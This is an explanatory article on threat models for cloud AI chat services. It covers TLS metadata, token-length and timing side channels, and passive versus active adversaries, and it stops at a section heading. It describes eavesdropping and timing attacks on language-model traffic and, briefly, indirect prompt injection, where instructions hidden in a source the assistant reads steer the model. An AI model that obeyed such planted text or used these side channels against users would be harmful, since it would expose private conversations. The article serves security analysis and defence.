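# Passive and active adversaries in threat models for cloud AI services

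## How a request reaches a cloud model and what encryption leaves visible

A cloud AI service runs a language model on the provider's machines, and people reach it over the internet through a browser, a phone app or their own program. Encryption hides the text of their conversations from outsiders in transit, but it doesn't hide that a conversation is taking place or the size and timing of each message. Researchers have found that this information can reveal a good deal about what a user asked and what the model answered. How much it reveals depends on the adversary. Someone who only records traffic in a café can do less than someone who can also query the model, insert text into a user's prompt or hold back packets, and a defence against recording may not stop these other attacks.

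Security researchers begin with a threat model. Internet engineers commonly use the definition in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as Request for Comments (RFC) 3552. It defines a threat model as a description of the capabilities an attacker is assumed to have against a resource, including information, computing power and control of the system. Designers use the model to identify the threats that concern them and to rule others explicitly out of scope.

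Threat models rule some threats out because nearly every system falls to an attacker with enough resources and determination, so no system could meet a claim of security without stated limits. In their model of the internet, Rescorla and Korver assume that the computers at the two ends of a conversation have not been compromised, because it is extraordinarily difficult to protect people once one end is compromised. They also assume that the attacker has "nearly complete control of the communications channel" between those computers and can read, remove or change any packet, or inject a forged one, without anyone noticing. They add that many attacks need far less than this, and that some need only the ability to read packets.

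In a chat with a language model, the two ends are the user's device and the provider. These assumptions exclude malware on the device and dishonest employees at the provider. A user may well care about both, which is a reason to read the assumptions behind any security claim before its conclusions.

### The path of one request

Suppose a user in a café types a question to a chatbot on a laptop. The laptop first looks up the network address for the provider's domain name. The operator of the lookup service sees this name, and the café's router can see it too unless the laptop encrypts the lookup. The laptop then opens a connection and starts TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that encrypts and authenticates web traffic. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) sets out the current standard, RFC 9846.

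A TLS connection begins with a handshake. The laptop sends a ClientHello message, which offers protocol versions, ciphers and the laptop's share of a key exchange. The server answers with a ServerHello, and both sides derive the same secret keys from these two messages. Rescorla (2024) explains in a draft of *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* that TLS encrypts everything after this phase, including the certificate that the server uses to prove its identity. The ClientHello is sent before the keys exist, so anyone on the path can read it. It normally contains the server's name, since one machine may host many sites. In *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, Rescorla, Oku and colleagues (2026) published a mechanism that encrypts this first message under a public key of the server. This hides the name when both sides support it, but every packet still needs a destination address,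 which alone often identifies the provider.

The prompt is encrypted when it leaves the laptop. The café's router forwards the packets, and whoever controls the router can record the metadata that encryption leaves visible, which includes each packet's size, time, direction and network addresses. People at the other tables may be able to collect some of it too. Rescorla and Korver noted in 2003 that any machine on a common type of office network could read traffic meant for its neighbours, that switches made this harder, and that on a wireless network an attacker needs only to receive the radio signal. Wi-Fi encryption has improved greatly since then. A neighbour who lacks the keys can't read the addresses inside the packets, but can still observe the size and time of each radio transmission.

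After the router, the victim's packets pass through the café's internet provider and often several other networks. All of these are on-path, meaning that they carry the victim's packets, and each can observe much the same information as the router. The router has usually replaced the laptop's local address with the café's public one, so the internet provider can't tell from the address which customer sent the traffic. Small network delays also change the spacing between packets, so an observer far from the server measures its timing less accurately. A virtual private network (VPN) hides the AI provider's address from the café and its internet provider, but the VPN company is then on-path itself. Rescorla and Korver mention that an attacker who is not on the path can tamper with internet routing so that traffic passes through a machine the attacker already controls, and then simply read it.

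TLS ends at the provider's front end, the machines that accept connections from the internet. They decrypt the request, check the account and pass the prompt to a server that runs the model. The provider decides how to protect the prompt between the front end and that server. Rescorla's TLS standard covers a connection between two endpoints. The 2024 draft states that when a machine ends one TLS connection and opens another, the protocol's security analysis applies to each connection separately, and that joining them safely raises questions beyond the standard. The same holds for the inspection proxies that some companies place between their staff and the internet. Such a proxy presents a certificate that the employee's computer accepts, decrypts the traffic, and then connects to the real server as a client. It reads all the traffic even though the encryption on both connections works as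 designed.

The reply takes the same route in reverse. The table below shows what each party on the route can see if the user isn't using a VPN.

| Position | Text of prompt and reply | Sizes and times | Addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's device | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wi-Fi router | No | Yes | The device's and the provider's |
| Internet provider and later networks | No | Yes | Usually the router's public address and the provider's |
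| Company proxy that ends TLS, if there is one | Yes | Yes | The device's and the provider's |
| AI provider's front end | Yes | Yes | The address from which the request arrived |
| Model server | Yes | Yes | Depends on what the front end passes on |

### Tokens, streaming and records

A language model generates its reply one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the model predicts each one from the prompt and all the tokens so far. At 50 tokens a second, a 500-token reply takes ten seconds. Most chat services stream the reply, sending it in pieces as the model generates it, so that users don't have to wait for the whole text. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), a study of encrypted chatbot traffic by two Microsoft researchers, describes services that send each token immediately and others that send tokens in small groups. In both cases, the timing of the traffic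 reflects the timing of the computation. An observer sees a long series of small messages, each with its own size and arrival time, rather than the single burst of data that an ordinary web page produces.

TLS divides a message into units called records before sending it, and each record holds at most 16,384 bytes of content. A 40,000-byte prompt needs at least three records. A single token fits easily in one, even with the labels and punctuation that the provider's software adds. TLS does not guarantee one record per token, because a sender may split data across several records or merge it into one. But when a server sends each token immediately so that it appears on the user's screen without delay, each token tends to get its own record.

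Each encrypted record starts with a five-byte header that anyone can read. One byte gives a content type and two give a version number, and these values are the same in every encrypted record. The last two bytes give the length of what follows, which must be readable because the receiver uses it to find where the record ends. An eavesdropper can therefore read the length directly instead of estimating it. The encrypted part contains the content, one byte for the true content type, any padding (meaningless bytes that make the record longer), and a few bytes that the cipher adds.

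The network may carry several short TLS records in one packet or spread a long record over many, so packet sizes only approximate record sizes. An observer who puts the packets back in order can get the record sizes by reading each record's header. McDonald and Bar Or captured traffic with tcpdump, a standard recording tool, took the sizes from the TLS record lengths, and noted the time between consecutive records.

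How the visible size relates to the hidden text is a matter of simple arithmetic. Modern ciphers preserve length, and McDonald and Bar Or write the relation as

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

where the ciphertext is the encrypted message, the plaintext is the original, and C is a constant. For AES-GCM, the cipher that every TLS 1.3 application must support unless its own profile lays down otherwise, the constant is easy to work out. The cipher adds 16 bytes for its integrity check, the true content type takes one byte and the header five, which makes 22. The provider's wrapping comes on top. If it takes 78 bytes around every token, the token itself travels with 100 bytes of fixed overhead.

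If a model produces four tokens of 3, 5, 3 and 9 bytes, and the server sends each in its own unpadded record with 100 bytes of overhead, the records measure 103, 105, 103 and 109 bytes. An observer who knows the overhead can subtract it to get the exact token lengths. In plain English text a character takes one byte, so these are also the character counts, including any space that belongs to the token. An observer who does not know the overhead can still tell that the second token is two bytes longer than the first, that the third is the same length as the first, and that the fourth is six bytes longer than either of them. Neither observer needs a key or has to break a cipher. Getting from the exact lengths to a likely sentence takes a separate inference.

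The subtraction does not always reveal the length of each token. If the server puts two tokens into each record under a single wrapper, the observer sees 108 and 112 bytes and recovers only the sums, 8 and 12. If the wrapper varies in length, for example because it includes a counter that grows from one digit to two, subtracting a fixed number can give slightly wrong results. Some older ciphers work in fixed blocks, often of 16 bytes, and round every message up to a whole number of blocks. Records of 103, 105 and 109 bytes would all become 112, so the observer could not tell the tokens apart by length. The ciphers in TLS 1.3 do not round lengths up, which saves bandwidth but shows eavesdroppers more exact lengths.

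### What the encryption guarantees

McDonald and Bar Or stress that none of this is a cryptographic flaw in TLS. This follows from how cryptographers define a secure cipher, usually through a game between an attacker and a referee who holds a secret key.

1. The attacker may ask the referee to encrypt messages of the attacker's choice, and studies the results.
2. The attacker submits two messages, M₀ and M₁, of equal length.
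3. The referee tosses a fair coin to pick one of them, encrypts it and hands over the result.
4. The attacker may ask for more encryptions, including of M₀ and M₁ again, and then guesses which message the referee picked.

Blind guessing succeeds half the time, so cryptographers measure an attacker by the advantage over it, Pr[correct guess] − ½. They accept the cipher if no attacker with realistic computing power achieves more than a negligible advantage, a property called indistinguishability. An advantage is negligible if, as the key grows longer, it shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in the key's length. The standard is demanding because the attacker chose both messages and only has to tell them apart. A cipher that meets it therefore reveals nothing useful about the content of a message, not even a single letter.

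The equal-length condition in the second step is easy to overlook, but it is crucial for streamed tokens. Without it, the attacker could submit "yes" and "no". With the overhead from the example above, the referee would return 103 bytes for "yes" or 102 for "no", and the attacker would win every time, however strong the cipher. Cryptographers impose the condition because hiding length entirely would require a sender to make every message as big as the biggest one it might ever send. The guarantee therefore covers only differences in content between messages of the same length.

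The game does not model time, so the attacker can learn nothing from when the referee's ciphertext arrives. A passive observer of a streamed reply (one who records traffic without changing, delaying, adding or removing any of it) receives hundreds of ciphertexts, whose arrival times depend on what the model was computing. A chatbot's privacy can therefore be attacked successfully even when its cipher has a sound security proof. The attack uses a side channel, which leaks information through a system's behaviour rather than its intended output. When the side channel is the metadata of encrypted communication, the method is usually called traffic analysis.

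TLS offers much more protection against someone who alters the traffic. Every cipher in TLS 1.3 provides authenticated encryption, which combines secrecy with a check for tampering. The sender's cipher takes as input the key, the content, the record header and a value that depends on the record's place in the sequence. The receiver's cipher returns either the original content or an error, and on an error the receiver must close the connection. The check fails if an attacker flips one bit of the encrypted text, edits the length in the header, repeats an old record or swaps two records. Rescorla intends these protections to hold even against an attacker with complete control of the network, as described in RFC 3552. However, TLS records contain no time stamp, so a record that arrives two seconds late still decrypts normally.

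Rescorla states in the introduction to the standard that TLS does not hide the length of the data it transmits, but that the two ends can pad records to obscure it. Before encrypting a record, the sender appends any number of zero bytes, up to the limit on record size. The receiver decrypts the record and scans backwards past the zeros to the byte that gives the content type. If the server in the example padded each record to 128 bytes, the records for all four tokens would have the same length. A sender may also transmit records with no content as cover traffic when the presence or absence of activity is sensitive.

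The standard says implementations "MAY choose to pad", where the capitals mean that padding is optional. Rescorla doesn't specify when to pad or by how much, calling this a complex topic outside the specification. RFC 8446, the 2018 version of the standard, also made padding optional. RFC 9846 has since made that version obsolete, according to the RFC Editor's notice of 11 July, *RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2026).

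TLS 1.3 permits padding, but implementations differ in how they use it. In *TLS1.3 record padding*, a message to the developers of the Java platform, Jeliński (2022) pointed out that Java's implementation was adding exactly 16 zero bytes to every record, and proposed to stop. The padding used bandwidth and hid nothing, because a fixed addition only raises C. In the example, the records would grow to 119, 121, 119 and 125 bytes, and the observer would subtract 116. OpenSSL, one of the most widely used TLS libraries, offered padding at that time but left it off by default. In the patch proposal *net/tls_sw*, Mallawa (2026) reported that the TLS code inside the Linux kernel had no support for padding, and proposed adding a random number of zeros to the records it sends. A service's use of TLS 1.3 therefore does not show that its records are padded. Services can also pad their messages before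 they reach TLS, and some providers have done so as a defence, so the behaviour of these libraries does not by itself determine how much a given chatbot exposes.

### Traces, and how researchers score an attack

To study what an observer can learn, researchers reduce each interaction to a trace, the recorded sequence of times, sizes and directions. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, write it as

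F = {(tᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ)}, i = 1, …, n

where tᵢ is the time of packet i counted from the start of the trace, sᵢ its size and dᵢ its direction. A simplified trace of the four-token reply might read (0.00, 640, out), (0.41, 103, in), (0.43, 105, in), (0.45, 103, in), (0.52, 109, in), with times in seconds and sizes in bytes. An observer could take from this that the user sent something short, that the server needed about four tenths of a second to begin, and that the last token came after a longer pause than the others. The pause may come from the model or from a busy network, and one trace alone cannot settle which.

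Studies differ in what they include in a trace. McDonald and Bar Or used the sizes and spacing of the records in the response. Pouryousef and colleagues used packets in both directions and assumed that their observer does not see network addresses. This makes their observer weaker than a real one at a router or an internet provider, who can normally read the AI company's address and so knows which traffic to look at. They also assumed that the observer can tell exactly where each interaction begins and ends, which gives it an advantage over a real one. A real connection may carry several exchanges in a row, and an eavesdropper has to separate them before analysing any of them.

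In most attacks on traces, the attacker collects traces with known labels, such as the prompt's topic or the model's name, trains a classifier on them, and applies it to the victim's trace. The results often include precision, the share of flagged traces that belong to the target class, and recall, the share of traces in the target class that the classifier flags.

An attack can have high recall but low precision, or the reverse, especially when the target is rare. Imagine an internet provider that watches a million conversations for a topic that comes up in 100 of them. Its classifier catches 90 of the 100, a recall of 90 per cent, and wrongly flags one per cent of the rest, or 9,999 conversations. Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged conversations are about the topic, so precision is about 0.9 per cent. A classifier that caught only ten of the 100 but raised no false alarms would have far lower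 recall, but it would be much more useful to an authority that wants to identify people.

Pouryousef and colleagues mainly use balanced accuracy, a single figure that averages recall over all classes, so a classifier can't score well merely by favouring the most common class. Random guessing among ten models would score about 10 per cent.

The choice of classes matters as much as the choice of measure. In a closed-world test, every trace belongs to a class the attacker trained on. Pouryousef and colleagues use this setting, which suits their purpose of comparing attacks under equal conditions, but a real observer would also have to deal with traces from other classes. A classifier trained on ten models always names one of those ten, so it will be wrong if the victim is using an eleventh.

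## How adversaries are sorted by what they can do

Security researchers often divide adversaries into passive and active ones, but they define the terms differently. Network engineers call an adversary active if it writes to the network, some language model researchers if it influences the prompt, and cryptographers who study joint computation if it departs from the protocol. The same adversary can be passive by one test and active by another, so to understand a claim that a service is safe from passive adversaries, the reader needs to know which test its author used.

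### Reading and writing packets

In the simplest test, from Rescorla and Korver, an attack is passive if the attacker only reads packets from the network and active if it requires writing them. They group attacks by the ability each one needs, because many attackers control only part of a network. An attacker who can only read can still capture a password that a program sends unencrypted. In a blind attack, the attacker sends forged packets without seeing the replies, so the ability to write is enough. For example, the attacker can ask a server to open many connections and complete none of them, until the server reaches its limit and turns away legitimate users.

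Many real attacks combine reading and writing. For example, an attacker might capture a password, which is passive, and then use it to log in, which is active. Logging in doesn't require a special position on the network unless the server checks each connection's source address.

Rescorla and Korver's list of active attacks covers replaying, inserting, deleting and modifying messages, and posing as each end to the other. It doesn't settle whether an attacker who only delays a packet is passive or active. *Confidentiality in the Face of Pervasive Surveillance* (Barnes, Schneier and colleagues, 2015, RFC 7624) defines a passive attacker more strictly, as one who intercepts packets but does not modify, add or remove any, or change how the network treats them, for instance by delaying or rerouting them. An attacker who interferes in any of these ways is active.

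The two definitions therefore classify an eavesdropper differently if they tamper with internet routing so that the victim's traffic passes through their own machine. Rescorla and Korver describe this as an active attack on the routing system that makes a passive attack on the victim possible. Under the later definition, the attack on the victim is also active, because the test is whether the victim's packets travel as they would have anyway, and here they take a different route. A spy who breaks into a router and copies everything that passes through it remains passive, because the packets' route is unchanged. Barnes and colleagues stress that "passive" and "active" do not refer to effort, and that some passive attacks involve breaking into devices and modifying them.

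A passive attack leaves the flow of packets unchanged, so a user and an AI provider could inspect every packet they exchange and find no sign of an eavesdropper. An active attacker can do more but risks detection at either end. In encrypted chats, delay is harder to detect than alteration because TLS detects an altered record but accepts a late one.

Barnes and colleagues also divide passive attacks into observation and inference. Observation takes information directly from the traffic, such as the sender and recipient in an email's unencrypted header. Inference derives something new through analysis. Their example is an observer who works out which web page someone visited by comparing the number of bytes transferred with the known sizes of files on the site. They write that encryption is generally enough to prevent direct observation of content, but gives less complete protection against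 inference. An eavesdropper on a streamed chatbot reply can observe that a record is 105 bytes long. Concluding that the record carries a five-letter token takes inference, which is easy if the overhead is known. Inferring from hundreds of such records that the user is worried about a tax debt is much less certain.

### What each kind of attack costs

Barnes and colleagues compare what different attacks demand of the attacker and treat discovery as the main risk. An attacker can lose its access or face prosecution only after someone has found and identified it. Passive observation requires access to a cable, a switch or a radio signal, and enough processing power to extract and store the traffic. Inference also requires analysing that traffic. The communicating endpoints can't detect a passive attack, but the network's operator might. A tap on an optical fibre weakens the signal, and a switch's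 configuration shows if it is copying traffic to a second port. If the operator is helping the attacker, the risk is that someone exposes their collaboration.

An active attacker faces these difficulties and some others. It often has to transmit, so on a wireless network someone with direction-finding equipment can locate it. It may also leave other evidence. For example, if it uses a certificate that an authority should not have issued, others may discover this through the public logs of a system called Certificate Transparency. Many active attacks also depend on getting a forged packet to the victim before the genuine one arrives. Barnes and colleagues estimated in 2015 that doing this on the internet's main links required hardware that could handle roughly 100 gigabits to one terabit per second.

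These costs apply to agencies that want to watch a large part of the internet without being noticed. An attacker in a café needs far less equipment, whether to listen or to inject packets. Listening is still cheaper and safer than injecting, so more people can mount a passive attack, and the victim has no way to notice it. That is a good reason to begin an analysis of chatbot privacy with the passive observer.

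### From Dolev-Yao to the off-path attacker

The strongest attacker model in common use comes from Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao's *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (1983). Its attacker can obtain, replace or suppress any message on the network and start conversations as a legitimate user, but it can't break the encryption. Richardson and Hoyland (2022), in *A taxonomy of eavesdropping attacks*, equate it with an attacker whose machine forwards the victim's packets, as a router or firewall does, and who can therefore read all the packets, choose which to forward, modify them and insert others. This attacker closely resembles the one in RFC 3552, which has nearly complete control of the channel.

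The Dolev-Yao attacker is weaker in one respect than a real eavesdropper, who can record the length and arrival time of encrypted messages. In the Dolev-Yao model, an encrypted message is a symbol that an attacker cannot open without the key. The symbol has no length or arrival time, so a proof of security against this attacker doesn't cover metadata.

A man-on-the-side is less powerful than an attacker who forwards the packets. It receives a copy of the traffic, perhaps from a fibre tap, and can send its own packets by another route, but it cannot stop or alter the originals. Its forgeries usually have to arrive before the genuine packets. Barnes and colleagues give as examples a packet that ends the victim's connection, a false answer to a lookup of a site's address, and an instruction that redirects an unencrypted web request. They place China's Great Firewall in this class because it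 blocks connections by injecting packets that close them. By contrast, the system researchers call the Great Cannon can take full control of a connection and modify content in transit. If TLS protects a chat, forged content would fail the integrity check, but a forged instruction to close the connection can still work because it belongs to TCP, the delivery protocol underneath TLS.

An off-path attacker in the usual sense sees none of the victim's packets and can only send forged ones. It is the weakest of these attackers but also the most common, since it can be anywhere on the internet. Rescorla and Korver tell designers to give more weight to attacks that work both off and on the path, and never to assume that all attackers are off-path.

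These attackers cannot all be ranked on a single scale of capability, because a passive observer can only read traffic and an off-path attacker can only inject it. A defence that defeats the first may do nothing against the second. For example, padding every record to the same size makes a recorded trace less informative but does not stop a forged packet from closing the connection.

The names are also less settled than textbooks suggest. Richardson and Hoyland's internet draft, which expired in April 2023 without settling the matter, lists several competing sets of terms. One, from discussions of the transport protocol QUIC, has on-path, limited on-path and off-path attackers, where "limited" means unable to delete packets. Another has a man-in-the-middle, a man-on-the-side and a man-in-the-rough, and a third has a malicious messenger, an oppressive observer and an off-path attacker. In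 the draft's introduction, "off-path" includes attackers who see a copy of the traffic, but a later passage gives the usual meaning as an attacker who sees nothing.

### Active through the prompt

Network definitions don't consider who writes the prompt, which matters a great deal for a language model. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) studies what an adversary can learn from the speed of a model's replies, and it uses "active" in a different sense. Its passive adversary, as in network definitions, monitors the connection without modifying any data. This adversary may be a malicious internet provider, someone who has compromised a router on the victim's path, or the owner of a device on the same wireless network. The paper's active adversary has some control over the content of the message sent to the model, but still sees nothing of the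 response except how long it takes.

Carlini and Nasr compare this to a chosen-plaintext attack, in which the attacker can request encryptions of any message it likes. Cryptographers grant the attacker this power when they define a secure cipher. The analogy is loose because Carlini and Nasr's adversary picks only part of the prompt and receives only times, while a chosen-plaintext attacker picks the whole message and receives the whole ciphertext. In both cases, however, the attacker can design an input to expose a hidden difference, rather than wait for the victim to send something revealing.

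Carlini and Nasr give the example of a company that sells a research tool. The tool sends users' questions to another company's language model, and the seller writes the template that surrounds each question. The user's device keeps the question private, so the seller can't read it or the answer. But the seller can make the device send several requests with different templates, and it can measure how long each response takes. Carlini and Nasr liken this to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a website's database query, cannot see the result, and deduces the hidden data from small differences in how the site responds.

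They acknowledge that this adversary may seem extremely strong. A bigger problem is that the scenario requires an unusual kind of app. Many developers route their users' text through their own servers before passing it to a model, and a dishonest one can read the questions there without a timing attack. The attack matters when the developer has promised that the text goes straight from the device to the AI provider, and outsiders have checked that it does.

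By the network definitions, this developer isn't active, because it doesn't interfere with packets in transit. It doesn't fit the passive class well either, because Rescorla and Korver assume that the computers at both ends haven't been compromised, and the developer's code runs on one of them.

Two kinds of adversary are called active, and separate names avoid confusing them. A traffic-modifying adversary changes, delays, drops or injects packets, so it is active in the network sense. A querying adversary sends its own queries as part of the attack or controls part of the victim's prompt, and is active even if it can't interfere with traffic in transit. One adversary may be both, such as an internet provider that delays packets and also buys an account to probe the service.

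### The provider that follows the rules

Cryptographers use "passive" and "active" in a third way in secure computation, the study of how several parties can compute a result together without showing each other their inputs. Two hospitals might want to count the patients they have in common without exchanging their lists. A passive adversary in this setting is a participant that follows the protocol correctly but keeps everything it receives and tries to learn from it. Cryptographers also call it semi-honest or honest-but-curious. An active, or malicious, participant departs from the protocol, perhaps by sending false values.

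An AI provider that answers every prompt properly but lets its staff browse the conversations is a passive adversary. It still learns more than any attacker on the network, because TLS encrypts the text in transit and the provider decrypts it. In cryptography, security against an honest-but-curious server means that the server can do its work without learning the input, which providers of ordinary chat services do not claim to offer.

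A provider can also be what Barnes and colleagues call a collaborator, a legitimate participant who passes information to an attacker. It may do this deliberately or without knowing, for example because an intruder has broken into its systems. A collaborator serves someone else's attack, whereas an honest-but-curious provider is itself the adversary. In both cases, the text leaks from a place where it is not encrypted.

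A collaborator can hand over a long-lived key once, which involves little contact and little risk. It can supply a fresh key for each session, which requires continuing contact or a change to its software. Or it can hand over the content itself, so that the attacker doesn't need to tap a cable and gets old conversations as well as current ones. But the content is often several orders of magnitude larger than the keys, so someone is more likely to notice the transfer. A government may be able to compel companies within its borders to take part, but has more trouble recruiting foreign ones.

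Intermediaries can also collaborate if they carry unencrypted data. Barnes and colleagues cite the US National Security Agency's MUSCULAR programme, in which collaborators gave the agency access to unencrypted traffic on cables between the data centres of companies such as Google and Yahoo. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be an unencrypted link between the provider's front end and the server that runs the model.

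### Who can do what

These abilities do not come in a fixed order, so listing them separately is safer than relying on the words "passive" and "active". One ability, which depends on prompt caching, has no counterpart in the network definitions. Some AI services cache prompts, reusing stored computation when a new prompt begins like an earlier one so that the answer starts sooner. If customers share the stored computation, one customer may be able to tell from a quick response that another has recently sent a similar prompt.

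| Adversary | Reads the victim's flow | Writes the flow | Sends its own queries | Chooses part of the victim's prompt | Shares a cache with the victim | Holds plaintext |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet provider | Yes, encrypted | Able to | With an account | No | With an account, if customers share one | No |
| Wi-Fi eavesdropper | Yes, encrypted | Not while it only listens | With an account | No | With an account, if customers share one | No |
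| Another customer | No | No | Yes | Only by planting text that the victim's assistant reads | If customers share one | No |
| Malicious app developer, as in Carlini and Nasr's scenario | Response times only | No | Yes | Yes | Possibly | No |
| AI provider | Yes | Yes, at its own end | Yes | Yes | Runs the cache | Yes |

A threat model has to state what an attacker does as well as where it sits, as the internet provider's row shows. Every internet provider can delay or drop its customers' packets, but one that only records them is a passive observer. Assuming a passive provider is therefore a choice to leave the stronger, active attack out of scope. A Wi-Fi eavesdropper can also become active by transmitting, but it then risks being located.

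If a cloud AI service shares its cache between customers, one customer can learn something about another using only an ordinary account. This adversary would rank at the bottom of any scale based on network access, because it is off-path and sees none of the victim's packets. No change to the victim's network connection would prevent the attack.

The app developer's entries depend on how the app works. If all users' requests run under the developer's account, those requests may share a cache with the developer's own queries even when the service separates accounts. If the text passes through the developer's server, the last column changes to "yes" and the other columns hardly matter.

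Adversaries can also pool their abilities. Barnes and colleagues allow even their idealised passive attacker to share information with other such attackers. An app developer who cannot observe response times might get them from someone who can watch the user's connection. Each would seem fairly harmless in a threat model that considered them separately.

### How a passive observer uses its own account

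Two rows of the table describe eavesdroppers who can send queries "with an account". Becoming a customer is the easiest way for an eavesdropper to get labelled traces for its classifier, so having an account doesn't automatically make it a querying adversary.

Carlini and Nasr's adversary can send any number of queries within a limited budget but cannot see the model's internals. In the simplest version of their attack, the adversary wants to know which of two prompts a victim sent. It first sends each prompt to the service many times, typically about 100 (250 for OpenAI's models), and records the intervals between the tokens of the replies. It then trains a classifier on the two sets of recordings. Later it records the victim's encrypted traffic and checks which set the new intervals resemble more closely.

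An eavesdropper that prepares by sending its own queries to the service is still passive. Those queries travel over a different connection from the victim's, usually at a different time, and do not affect the trace that the victim's request produces. With a shared cache, the adversary is active, because it learns about the victim by sending queries whose response times depend on what the victim sent earlier.

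A provider can limit the rate of queries or close suspicious accounts, which would make it harder for an adversary to collect training data. But 500 requests look much like ordinary use, and the provider cannot know that a customer is also recording someone else's traffic in a café. The adversary may need to collect new examples, since a service's timing can change when its operator changes the software. It can still make all its queries from home, without sending anything on the victim's network.

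### The adversary's task as a game

Carlini and Nasr define a game to specify precisely what counts as a successful attack. It begins with a predicate φ, a yes-or-no question about a conversation. The question can be narrow (whether the message is exactly a certain sentence), broad (whether it concerns medical advice), or in between (whether it contains the number 527).

1. The user tosses a fair coin to decide whether to send a message for which φ is true or one for which it is false.
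2. The model streams its reply as a sequence of tokens. Each message mᵢ in the exchange has a time tᵢ.
3. Perfect encryption hides the messages, so the adversary sees only the times t₁, …, tₙ.
4. The adversary guesses whether φ is true of the conversation.

The attack succeeds if

Pr[correct guess] > ½

The game resembles the one that defines a secure cipher, except that here the cipher is assumed to be perfect and only timing can leak information. In the active version, Carlini and Nasr let the adversary choose some text q that the user's device joins to the user's secret text p. The adversary sees how long the model takes to process the combined prompt, and aims to choose q so that the times depend on p as much as possible.

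The threshold of one half is deliberately low. An adversary that guesses correctly 51 per cent of the time has shown that something leaks, though it has learned very little about any one user. Small leaks become more serious when the adversary can repeat the measurement. Suppose its guess from a single reply is right 60 per cent of the time, and it observes 25 replies for which the correct answer is the same. If the errors are independent, a majority vote over its guesses will be right about 85 per cent of the time. A passive observer has to wait for the user to ask 25 related questions, but an adversary that controls part of the prompt may be able to trigger all 25 requests itself, which is a large part of the advantage of being active.

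The game's results need careful interpretation for two reasons. First, the coin makes the two answers equally likely, which hides the problem of false alarms about rare topics. Second, the definition doesn't specify which messages the user draws from on each side of the coin. If every message about medicine were long and every other message short, an adversary could win without detecting anything medical. The experimenter has to prevent this by matching the two sets, and a success rate is hard to judge without knowing how they were matched.

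The game also gives the adversary less information than Carlini and Nasr used in some of their own experiments. Perfect encryption in their sense hides the size of a message, but real TLS reveals it to an eavesdropper. In their attack on Anthropic's Claude 3, they used packet sizes to work out how many tokens each packet contained and correct their timings. A defence that removes every difference in timing would defeat the adversary in the game but could still leave message lengths exposed.

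### Where the AI security catalogues put the eavesdropper

Organisations that deploy AI often begin a threat model from a published catalogue. One is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 100-2. It classifies attacks by five features: the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle, the attacker's goals, the attacker's capabilities and access, and the attacker's knowledge.

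Adversaries of predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast rather than generate text or images, can be sorted by six capabilities. An attacker may control some of the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs at test time or the source code. It may have query access, which means it can submit inputs and receive the model's predictions, as a customer of a cloud service does. The sixth, called "label limit", is whether it can control the labels on training examples.

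None of these six capabilities covers reading someone else's traffic. A passive observer in a café submits nothing to the victim's conversation and receives no predictions from it. The observer has query access when collecting training traces through their own account, but only to prepare for the attack. Carlini and Nasr's active adversary fits only partly, because it influences the input, somewhat like an attacker with control over test data, but never sees the output. The index of attack classes, which covers both predictive and generative AI, also has no entry for traffic analysis.

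The catalogue's purpose probably explains this. Vassilev and colleagues define their field as the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. An observer who reads token lengths from TLS records exploits how a service delivers text, and would succeed just as well if a human typed the answers one word at a time. Timing attacks are harder to place, since a reply may speed up where the next words are easy for the model to predict.

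Vassilev and colleagues' categories of attacker knowledge apply unchanged to eavesdroppers. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its defences. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing but may be able to send queries, and gray-box attackers fall in between. Carlini and Nasr's adversary is black-box. Vassilev and colleagues also warn that researchers in their field have repeatedly published defences that they had tested against relatively weak adversaries and that stronger attacks later broke. They recommend testing against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defence and adjusts to it. For a chatbot that pads its records, such an attacker would be an observer who trains a new classifier on padded traces.

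*ATLAS* (2020), published by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, follows the course of an attack. It sorts entries into tactics, the attacker's aims at each stage, and techniques, the ways to achieve them. In the July 2026 edition, four techniques describe how an attacker gains access to a model: using its programming interface, using a product that contains it, obtaining the whole model with its parameters, or altering the physical surroundings from which it takes its data. MITRE labels the first two "realized" and the other two "demonstrated".

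All four concern access to a model, and none requires a position on the victim's network. The entry on products comes closest to describing an eavesdropper, because it notes that such access may reveal details of the model or its inferences "in logs or metadata". But that attacker uses the product rather than watching another person use it. ATLAS is more helpful on how an adversary might choose part of a victim's prompt. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page, database or other source that the victim's assistant will read, usually to make the model misbehave. An adversary who could also observe response times might use the same method to plant text for a timing attack.

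MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its catalogue of conventional cyberattacks, and describes their techniques as complementary. ATT&CK does cover attacks on the network. According to the copy published by the security vendor Glexia, its entry on adversary-in-the-middle attacks covers attackers who abuse common network protocols to force a device's traffic through a system they control. They can then alter the traffic or only record it, and ATT&CK calls the recording network sniffing. Describing Carlini and Nasr's passive adversary in MITRE's terms would require both catalogues, ATT&CK for the network sniffing that captures the victim's trace and ATLAS for the access to the model's programming interface that the training queries need.

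## Reconstructing text from packet lengths

A passive observer's most ambitious aim is to recover the words of a conversation. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) showed that this was sometimes possible. They trained a language model to turn the lengths of a chatbot's tokens back into English, and it reproduced some of ChatGPT's opening sentences exactly. Most of the providers they warned changed their streaming within about a month, so these results are now out of date. The method still shows what token lengths reveal, and in October 2025 a second attack, NetEcho, applied the same idea to services that send tokens in groups.

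Both attacks begin with the reply, because the prompt normally travels as one message and an eavesdropper can see only its total size. The eavesdropper then infers the question from the reply, which is easy when the chatbot starts by repeating the question.

### Why lengths narrow down the text

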